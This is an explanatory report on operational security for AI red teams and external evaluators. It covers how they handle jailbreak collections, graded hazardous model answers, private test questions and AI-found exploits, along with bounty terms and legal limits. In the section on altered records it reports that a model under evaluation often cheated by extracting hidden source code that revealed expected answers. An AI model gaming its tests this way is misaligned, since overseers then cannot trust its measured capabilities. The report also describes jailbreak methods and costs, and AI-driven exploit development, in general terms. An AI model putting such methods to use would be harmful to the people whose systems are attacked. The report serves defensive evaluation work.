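# Operational security for AI red teams and the dangerous material they hold

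## What AI red teams do and what they are left holding

An AI red team is a group that attacks an AI system with permission, to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards before others do. The name comes from war games and computer security, in which a red team plays the enemy. The target may be a bare language model or a finished product built around one, such as an assistant that summarises a user's email. The harms that red teams look for range from leaked personal data to help with making a weapon. Some red teams work for the company that builds the system, and others work for an external evaluator, a private or governmental organisation that tests the company's models or safety practices.

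Red teamers look for harms that benchmarks miss, because a benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions and measures only harms that somebody has already thought of. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Microsoft in which testers wanted to know whether a model could run scams. They wrote a prompt assuring the model that nobody would come to harm, added notes on persuasion tactics, and connected the model to speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation. In answering their question, they also built a prototype of an automated scammer.

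Red teaming is awkward because a successful test produces an example of what the team was looking for. This report uses "dangerous artifact" to mean anything red teamers produce or hold that could help a thief, or the reader of a leak, do harm. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent, are one example. Others are the hazardous answers that testers draw out of a model, passwords to models that do not refuse harmful requests, and notes on unfixed software flaws. Protecting these artifacts requires operational security, which means working out which of the team's information an adversary could use, how they could get it, and how to stop them.

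### Who does the testing

Large developers have their own red teams. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft set one up in 2018 and that by October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. An internal team works on company machines under company rules, so most of what it produces stays in-house.

Outside testers differ in what they study and how they are organized. METR is a nonprofit that measures, among other things, how long a software task a model can complete on its own. Since October 2026, a METR team has had employee-like access at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under an arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from its overseers. Apollo had been a nonprofit project, but Apollo Research (2026) announced in January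 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff are to spend four months working inside OpenAI.

Governments also test models. Research at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, includes red teaming and cyber capabilities. Commercial testers include the security firm Irregular. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 among the outside work published after company review. General consultancies have also begun testing models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Some evaluators cover a single field, such as SecureBio, which specializes in biology.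 OpenAI drew on its Virology Capabilities Test, among other outside evaluations.

Members of the public also hunt for flaws in return for a bounty. They may have signed nothing beforehand, and whatever they find stays on their own computers until they report it. Some search the evaluators' own systems. METR (2026) paid a bounty to an independent researcher who had found a security flaw in one of its public web tools.

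No common set of rules covers all these people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public products and information, and that developers who grant more access usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### One engagement, from access to archive

Suppose that before releasing a new model, a developer hires an outside evaluator to find out whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon.

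Testers first sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive credentials, usually an API key, which is a string of characters that their software sends to the developer's servers in place of a password. The access this gives them varies widely. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a second version described as "railfree", and the model's hidden chain of thought, the written reasoning that developers usually keep from ordinary users. It also provided a set-up guide, answers to a questionnaire about risk, and information about incidents inside the company. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI has let testers try models both with and without safety measures. The most permissive kind is a helpful-only model, which lacks the training or filters that would make it refuse harmful requests. Developers can also remove only the safeguards that run outside the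 model. Anthropic did this in some 2026 cyber evaluations, leaving off the usual classifiers and monitoring but keeping the models' safety training.

Before testing begins, the evaluator already has access keys and confidential documents, and knows that an unreleased model exists. The keys are stored wherever the testing software runs, typically on a rented cloud server and sometimes also on a laptop.

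Next the testers write attacks. Microsoft's team found that simple handwritten methods often work as well as mathematical ones, or better. One model that usually refused illegal requests in plain text often complied when the testers laid the same sort of instruction over an image. Microsoft's testers record the system, the kind of person they were imitating, the weakness, the impact, and the steps somebody else would need to reproduce the attack. A good record of a finding matters for security because it is also a set of instructions for the attack. The evaluator keeps it in shared folders and code repositories, and the developer may have the prompts too, since they all passed through its servers.

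Each exchange with the model produces a transcript, and some of the model's answers are hazardous in themselves. One copy goes into the evaluator's database, which is often hosted by a cloud company, and another normally goes into the developer's logs. OpenAI sometimes grants evaluators "zero data retention", meaning it does not store the prompts and answers. This protects the evaluator's methods from OpenAI, but it can leave the evaluator with the only copy.

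Someone then has to judge whether the answers would work, and in biology that takes biologists. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to run their own scenarios from beginning to end on a helpful-only model. The specialists scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves, and marked where it gave step-by-step help and where it gave only summaries. These grades may be the most useful part of the file to a thief, because a layman can't tell sound advice from nonsense in a thousand raw transcripts but can use an expert's notes to find the few worth reading. Graders are often contractors, so their laptops and email accounts may hold another set of copies.

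The red team's last task is to write the report. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat the outputs of unreleased models, and any work testers make with them, as OpenAI's confidential information, and require testers to get written approval before they publish. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol went through such a review, which METR says did not change its conclusions. When a review removes sensitive details, the red team and the developer both still hold the drafts and the full text.

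When the engagement ends, the files stay where they are. Under one of OpenAI's excerpts, the duty of confidence ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. That term is sensible for commercial information, which goes out of date, but laboratory advice about a pathogen will still be useful after two years, and so will a jailbreak unless the developer has fixed the weakness behind it.

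### Operational security in five steps

The method for thinking about this comes from the Vietnam War. By the summer of 1966, American bombing was doing less damage than commanders expected. NSA's *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a declassified history, describes how the commanders came to suspect that US forces were giving the raids away themselves. A team code-named Purple Dragon studied the operations from the enemy's point of view to find what was tipping him off, and called its approach "operations security".

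A presidential directive later made the approach a standard process for US agencies with national security work. Interagency OPSEC Support Staff's *The National OPSEC Program* (1990) gives the five steps:

1. Identify critical information: what would do damage in an adversary's hands.
2. Analyse threats: who wants it, and what they are able to do.
3. Analyse vulnerabilities: how the work is really done, and where it leaks.
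4. Assess risk: match the threats to the vulnerabilities and decide what comes first.
5. Apply countermeasures, then keep checking, since the process is a cycle.

Operational security differs from ordinary security in its attention to indicators, which are pieces of harmless-looking information that an outsider can combine to work out a secret. They tend to come from administration, budgets and logistics, which people rarely think of as secret. AI evaluators produce many of them. METR (2026) advises its staff not to put sensitive details in calendar entries, because screens outside meeting rooms display the entries. It also advises them not to confirm that METR lacks access to a particular model, since an outsider can learn a lot by elimination, and not to bet on public prediction markets about matters they may have inside knowledge of.

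Larkfield, a fictional evaluator, has ten staff and two rival developers as clients. Its critical information includes a key to one client's helpful-only model, graded biology transcripts, and a list of jailbreaks that still work on the other client's public product. The threats include criminals who want free or unrestricted use of a model. To find its vulnerabilities, Larkfield traces a week of actual work and learns that an employee has pasted the key into a script on a personal cloud server, a contractor grades transcripts on a home laptop, and the lobby screen shows clients' names.

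For the fourth step, ODNI's *Understanding OPSEC* (2023), a bulletin from the US intelligence director's office, offers a formula: risk = threat × vulnerability × impact. With invented scores from 1 to 5, Larkfield's sheet might look like this:

| Weak point | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key to the helpful-only model on a personal server | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Graded transcripts on a contractor's laptop | 2 | 3 | 5 | 30 |
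| Clients' names on the lobby screen | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

The products give a rough order of work and should not be treated as measurements. They also don't account for whether a loss can be reversed. The transcripts score less than half as much as the key, but the developer can cancel a stolen key in minutes, and nobody can undo the theft of a transcript. Larkfield might therefore reasonably deal with the laptop first.

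Most of its countermeasures are cheap: keys are kept only on company servers and have a spending limit, graders can read transcripts in a viewer but not download them, and calendar entries use code names. The 1990 monograph acknowledges that sometimes no affordable protection exists, and the manager must then accept the loss or cancel the operation. For Larkfield, cancelling would mean turning down the helpful-only model or asking to use it on the developer's premises.

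### Secrets read, records altered, access abused

An intruder can hurt an evaluator in different ways, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

The familiar danger is that someone reads material they should not. METR came close to this in May 2026, when a bug in its public transcript viewer made unpublished evaluation data accessible, including some output from sensitive models. METR believes that the hackers probing its systems at the time never found the bug. It has to infer this from logs, because copying a file does not change it.

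Altered records are a less obvious problem. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a few labels can change a result. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published both numbers and called neither robust. An intruder who could secretly relabel those runs could have changed a finding about a frontier model without stealing anything. An insider could have done the same, and encryption against outside readers would not have detected it.

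Access to a model can also be more valuable than any file. In March 2026 a thief took one of METR's API keys and used about $600,000 of model credits over three weeks. The key gave access only to public models, so the loss was limited to computing time. A key to a helpful-only model would have let the thief keep getting answers that the public product refuses to give.

### Other people's secrets

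Discussion of AI security often centres on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. A leading model's weights are very large files that belong to one company, and hardly anyone needs to look at them, so the company can keep them in a few places and watch for bulk transfers. The material an evaluator has to protect, by contrast, is mostly text. An API key takes up one line, and a jailbreak may fit in a chat message. Staff cannot lock this material away, because their job requires them to read it, discuss it and send it to graders.

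They also belong to somebody else. The 1990 monograph observes that an organisation must sometimes protect another organisation's core secrets, especially when its role is to support others. Evaluators are an extreme case, since they support several competitors at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also named METR as one of four groups, a month after METR's team had started at Anthropic. A spy interested in all four developers could try to break into METR instead of each developer separately.

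An evaluator with several clients has to keep each client's secrets from the others, which in practice means limiting which of its own staff can see them. METR gives each unreleased model an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers assigned to an evaluation see that model's answers. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires every new project to start at the highest level of restriction and staff to justify any loosening.

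Rules like these are harder to keep in a small organisation. At Larkfield, the same biologist might be the only person able to grade both clients' models, and no barrier can keep what she learns from one client out of her work for the other. Evaluators also lack a large developer's security staff. METR already had outside consultants and regular audits, but it reported hiring a security lead only after the two incidents of 2026, and in July it was still planning to hire a full-time security engineer.

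## Jailbreak collections and hazardous answers

After a few weeks of biology testing, the project folder at Larkfield, the fictional evaluator, holds four kinds of material side by side:

- Attack prompts, the inputs that got past the model's safeguards.
- Elicited outputs, the answers the model gave once it had stopped refusing.
- Grades, the scores and comments in which a specialist judged whether each answer would work.
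- Private test questions with their answer key, which Larkfield puts to every new model so that it can compare them.

Staff store test questions, attack prompts, answers and grades together because they use them together, but a thief would get something different from each. An attack prompt is useful only while it works on some model, whereas an answer can be used without any model once somebody has it. A grade is useless without the answer it belongs to. A test question may contain nothing harmful, and leaking it does damage mainly by spoiling later tests.

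### What a grade adds

A novice without an expert's grades has to try laboratory procedures that look competent in order to choose between them, and each trial uses up materials and takes weeks.

Suppose a task has five stages, and the model has offered four plausible methods for each, only one of which works. If mistakes show up only at the very end, a novice will need an average of about 512 attempts at the whole task to find the right one of the 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If each stage reveals its own failures, the novice will need an average of two and a half tries per stage, or about twelve in all. A novice who has an expert's grades for the methods will need five, one per stage. The grades therefore help most when the work gives little feedback along the way.

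Anthropic uses similar reasoning in a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, published in 2026 with its explanation of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. A jailbreak scores lower if it yields many answers and only some of them work, because the attacker still has to sort them. That sorting takes expertise, which a grader's notes provide.

The argument has limits. Specialists often grade answers by reading them, without testing anything in a lab, so their grades can be wrong. A bare score of three out of five also reveals much less than a comment that corrects the model's mistake, which adds knowledge the model didn't have. And grades become less useful to a thief as models improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that the best systems were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If nineteen answers in twenty are right,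 a thief hardly needs the grades, and the main danger is in the raw transcripts.

### The argument about stolen jailbreaks

A jailbreak collection looks like the obvious thing to steal. The argument that its theft would do serious harm has four premises:

1. The attacks still work when the thief comes to use them.
2. The thief could not have found equally good attacks cheaply.
3. The attacks transfer to other models, so that one developer's repair doesn't end the danger.
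4. The answers they unlock give real help to somebody who means harm.

The argument can do without transfer if the original target stays unrepaired, but it needs the rest.

Most of the evidence concerns "universal" jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful questions put to one model but may not work on any other model.

### How long a jailbreak lasts

Nobody publishes the data needed to calculate how long the average jailbreak lasts. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose an independent clearing house that would, among other things, report how long each developer takes to fix an attack. Until something like it exists, the only evidence comes from individual cases, which vary enormously.

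CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The attack relied partly on ordinary software flaws, which engineers can usually fix at a specific place in the code, but a jailbreak may not have a specific place to fix. Anthropic's draft scale lets assessors rate an attack as more severe when it exploits something that will take a long time to patch.

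Other attacks still work on later models. *Security Stress Test*, which the safety research group FAR.AI published in May 2026, describes a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model that worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Reporting an attack doesn't guarantee that the developer will fix it. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025, with screenshots of the harmful answers, and received only an automated reply.

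Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer can't change the copies already on other people's computers. The developer can strengthen the next version, but a jailbreak for an existing copy keeps working for as long as somebody has that copy.

A red team's collection therefore probably mixes attacks that still work with attacks that don't. Attacks that the team reported months ago to a responsive developer have probably stopped working. Those that still work are recent discoveries, attacks on models that nobody is fixing, and attacks whose seriousness the developer disputes. Such disputes seem to be common. Gleave runs FAR.AI and tests unreleased models for several developers. He and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen but contest severity and set their own timetables for updates.

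### What it costs to find another

Evaluators have measured the time and money it takes to break a model's safeguards. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his red team's work at UK AISI, compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the older one in about ten minutes, using an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours for the newer one. It had broken every model it tried. In May 2026 The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI had got past OpenAI's newest ChatGPT safeguards in about six hours. The seven-hour and six-hour results come from different models and perhaps different subjects, so they don't establish a trend, but they give no sign that jailbreaking had become too hard for a skilled team.

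*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. FAR.AI attacked all four under identical conditions. An attacker could jailbreak either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for less than $300, and in Grok's weakest subject $24 was enough. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower bound for one set of methods and doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned one that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

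Large groups of testers have struggled to break the strongest defences. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in a prototype set of filters. A public challenge followed in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants took part in over 300,000 chats, and that one team found a universal jailbreak and another found a borderline one.

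Jailbreaks that work against weaker defences are plentiful and free. Many jailbreakers post what they find on social media. A researcher who co-wrote the disclosure article had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models just by combining public techniques. Automation may also lower the price of jailbreaks for harder targets. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

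These figures suggest a rough upper limit on what a thief gains from a stolen jailbreak:

gain ≤ p × min(C, D)

Here p is the chance that the attack still works, C is the cost of finding or buying an equivalent, and D is how much more the protected model's answers are worth to the thief than answers from a model that anyone can already misuse. If p is one half and C is $24, the theft is worth at most $12. If C is $14,000, the theft may be worth $7,000 if D is at least that large. This estimate fits a criminal with money and contacts, but it understates the gain to a loner who has no skill at jailbreaking and can't hire someone without giving himself away.

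D may be small, because someone satisfied with the answers an open-weight model gives has no need to steal an evaluator's. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested a leading open-weight model in November. It complied with 0.3% of harmful requests made directly, and with up to 99.4% once the testers added one short, reusable attack. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

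### Whether attacks carry over to other models

The evidence is mixed on whether jailbreaks transfer between models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 interview, covers jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked directly on frontier systems. The DeepSeek attack carried over from one version to the next.

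FAR.AI's prices, however, suggest that attacks do not move freely between models. Breaking Claude Fable 5 cost a hundred times as much as breaking Grok, a gap that would not exist if the cheap attacks on Grok had also worked on Claude. Davies credits such differences to deliberate investment, for instance in separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges. Even within one model, his team needed about five hours to get biological help that the company had worked to block, but about ten minutes to get other harmful material.

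A stolen attack is most likely to carry over to weakly defended models, for which the thief could easily have found an attack anyway. The theft matters more when the attack also gets past another company's strongest filters, but it is hard to tell from public results how often that happens.

### Whether the answers help

Models have become good at answering biology questions. In late 2024, AISI first saw models write experimental protocols that reviewers judged accurate, and laboratory work has since shown that such protocols are feasible. Transformer covered the findings under the headline *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Malicious users evidently expect help too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons, explosives and planning attacks.

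Building a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as good advice. An attacker needs less beyond the answer in cybersecurity, where the answer can be a working program.

How much an answer helps also depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same result today would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A red team could reasonably re-rate its own archive as public models improve. Common ratings would make that easier. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed some.

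On this evidence, losing an ordinary jailbreak collection would do modest harm, since most of its contents have either expired or have easy-to-find substitutes. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a few new, unreported universal jailbreaks against the best-defended models. Anthropic's scale roughly indicates how much secrecy matters for these. It adds up four scores: how far an attack takes somebody beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. A confidential attack scores zero on the last, and publishing it raises that score to the maximum.

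Most of the objections don't apply to stolen answers. A thief who already has the answers doesn't care whether the jailbreak still works, whether it transfers to other models, or what another would cost. He only needs to know which answers are good, and a graded file includes a specialist's assessment of them.

### What bug bounties require of participants

Developers impose strict secrecy on their bounties for biological jailbreaks. OpenAI has run a series of these bounties. The first three required participants to find a single prompt that would make the model answer every question on a set list, which had ten questions in 2025 and five for GPT-5.5.

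| Applications opened | Model | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (and GPT-5.5 until 27 July) | $50,000 |

The terms of OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) contain the same sentence: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Completions are the model's answers. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the scheme into a continuing private programme (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

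Anthropic has used HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, from May 2025, invited researchers to attack filters the company had not yet released. The terms of Anthropic's biological programme, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, forbid participants to disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent. Anthropic's ordinary security bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company provides an email address for reporting them.

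In 2026 Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, on quite different terms. It pays nothing, but anyone may report without signing an agreement, may publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who don't think cyber is the lesser risk, attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly forced the suspension of Fable 5 over its cyber abilities.

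Their criticism of the biological terms is partly about safety. If a jailbreak works on two companies' models, a researcher who has reported it to one may not be free to tell the other, and the second model stays open to attack. The critics would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers give a general account once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers as an exception to the secrecy terms.

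There is some reason to keep the prompts secret after a fix, because small changes might make an old attack work on a new model. It is much harder to see the danger in reporting only that a researcher found a universal jailbreak in April and the company fixed it in June.

These agreements also leave a gap in operational security, because they keep honest people from publishing but don't stop a burglar from copying a participant's laptop. A bounty hunter working at home may hold a file worth $50,000 to its legitimate buyer and have no security staff or separate work computer.

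### Test questions that stop measuring anything

A leaked test question can do damage even if no criminal reads it, because developers train models on huge quantities of text from the web. If a private question and its answer end up on a public page, the next model may memorize them, and its test score will then be a poor measure of its ability.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, written and reviewed by virology experts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses the 107 questions that need no images and gives the experts' score on them as 21.1%. A model that beats the experts on such a test gives its developer a reason to strengthen safeguards, as long as the result is genuine. The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a thief would learn less from it than from Larkfield's graded transcripts,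 and the theft would mainly damage the test's value as a measurement.

Suppose a model can answer 30% of such questions without having seen them, and 40% of the test has leaked into its training data. If it answers every leaked question correctly, its score becomes 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 30% = 58%. The developer might then restrict a model that is less capable than it seems. A company could also train a model to refuse or fail only the leaked questions, which would make it appear safer than it is.

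SecureBio guards against this with a holdout set, a separate group of questions that it shares with nobody outside the organization. In the example, the model would still score 30% on the holdout set, and the gap between 30% and 58% would reveal the leak. Small leaks are harder to detect because, with fifty held-out questions, chance alone typically shifts a 30% score by six or seven points in either direction.

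SecureBio also withholds the solutions and scoring information for its private tests from the companies. It gives them only overall results, so they can't tell which questions a model got wrong, and its contracts forbid training on the tests. An evaluator that sends questions to a developer's server exposes them to the developer unless it has an arrangement such as zero data retention, but it can still withhold the answer key.

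Marker strings, also known as canary strings, help prevent and detect accidental leaks of test files. The evaluator generates a long random string that appears nowhere else and puts it into every test file. Developers who cooperate search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. Evaluators can search the web for the string to find stray copies. They can also give a model the first half of the string and see whether it produces the rest. If it does, the model has almost certainly trained on a document containing the string.

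The method fails easily. Anyone who copies a question into a forum post, rewords it or translates it will probably leave the string out, and a developer can ignore the string. A model's failure to complete the string is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't seen the question. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises evaluators to use private or newly written tasks where they can, and to check whether a model already knows details of a task before it starts.

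Some material is useful only if other researchers can have it. CAIS and SecureBio's *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora* is the request form for a collection of biology papers used in research on "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a model. Applicants must promise not to pass the collection on to anyone else and must name every collaborator who may see it, which gives the owners a list of people to ask if the papers leak.

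When a test leaks, specialists have to write new questions, check them, and measure how well human experts do on them. Scores on the new test may not be comparable with scores on the old one.

### Answers that the law restricts

For a few kinds of output, an evaluator may commit a crime just by producing or holding the material, even if nobody steals it.

Sexual images of children are the clearest case. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child, or an image that looks like such a photograph, and another statute covers possession. A tester who asks an image model for such a picture to test its safeguards may commit the offence as soon as they fail. Encrypting the image or keeping it in a locked room does not prevent this, because making or having the image is itself an offence.

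In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise testers, including AI developers and child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Authorised testers could then legally check whether a model can produce these images. An evaluator needs an authorisation that is in force, names the evaluator and covers the planned test, and good intentions or a contract with the developer are no substitute.

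American federal law was more restrictive for testers in 2025, with no general exemption for red teaming. Its ban on child sexual abuse material includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. Someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police has a narrow defence against a possession charge, but it doesn't excuse producing them. A tester without legal protection can still examine the safeguards indirectly, for instance by checking whether a filter blocks a written request while the image generator is disconnected.

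Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is restricted without an official having to classify it. Read literally, the rule covers a design that a private person works out alone or that a language model produces from public sources.

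The courts have never settled how far that reading holds. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The Act's main criminal penalties for passing on Restricted Data apply only to someone who intends to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or has reason to believe that this will result. An evaluator who receives an answer that may contain Restricted Data has therefore not necessarily committed a crime, but emailing it to a colleague for an opinion would be rash.

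Grading these answers makes the problem worse. A tester without a security clearance can't tell whether a model's account of a weapon is accurate. A weapons scientist can, but by marking it "correct" she may confirm a secret, even if every word of the answer came from public sources.

From 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, tested Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting. It then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that staff without clearances could use. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it trained and tested on artificial conversations. In August 2025 the company announced that the classifier had distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. This approach let Anthropic apply the experts' judgement to its product without needing a file of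 graded weapons answers.

American law has no equivalent "born secret" rule for biology, so a laboratory procedure that a model writes is usually legal to possess. Export controls may still restrict sending some technical information abroad or showing it to a foreign colleague, and SecureBio takes legal advice on them. In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to hold information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but people with a reasonable excuse, such as academic research, have a defence. An evaluator relying on that defence would benefit from a written record of why it sought each dangerous answer and why it still needs to keep the answer.

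## Unpatched vulnerabilities and exploit chains found with AI

A cyber evaluation can leave its testers holding a working attack on software that millions of people run.

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something its maker meant to prevent. If the maker doesn't know about the vulnerability or hasn't yet fixed it, it is a zero-day, and users have no update to install. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability. Attackers often need to use several flaws in sequence, which is called an exploit chain. For example, the first flaw may give an attacker control of a single browser tab, and a second may then let them reach the rest of the computer. Chains make it harder to decide which findings to lock away, since a bug that a reviewer rated as minor may be the only one somebody else still needs to complete a chain.

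### Planted flaws and real ones

Many cyber tests produce nothing worth stealing. AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which experts have arranged vulnerabilities into a route for the model to find. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The planted flaws exist only inside the exercise, so a thief who copied the transcripts could spoil the test for later models but couldn't use the flaws to break into other systems.

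Evaluators now also test models on real software, partly because developers need to know whether their models can find and exploit flaws in it. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-defended real systems without human help. The most direct way to check is to let the model try, and if it succeeds, the testers then have the exploits. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, during expert-led testing, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them.

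Outside evaluators do similar work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels, and neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" class.

The transcript of such a challenge also contains every command the model gave, including failed attempts and fixes. An attacker could use these commands to adapt the exploit to another version of the product.

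### What Mythos Preview found

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The aim was to let them fix important software before attackers had comparable models. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

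Those flaws came partly from testing the model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's red team had measured Mythos Preview by having it search for new zero-days. The team was most worried that the model could turn separate flaws into building blocks and join them into complete attacks.

According to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version.

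Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these serious ones by then. About 91% were real, but only 62% were high or critical, so the model was much better at finding flaws than at judging their severity. One of the confirmed serious flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library found in billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that would have let an attacker pass off a fake bank website as genuine. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

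### The hardened network of December 2026

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a new cyber range with no deliberately planted attack route. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

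The models started with a connection to the network, no passwords, and a single instruction to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

The two successful models did original security research to get in. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

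*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's reasons for not treating the result as a forecast for real companies. The models ran without their cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer computers.

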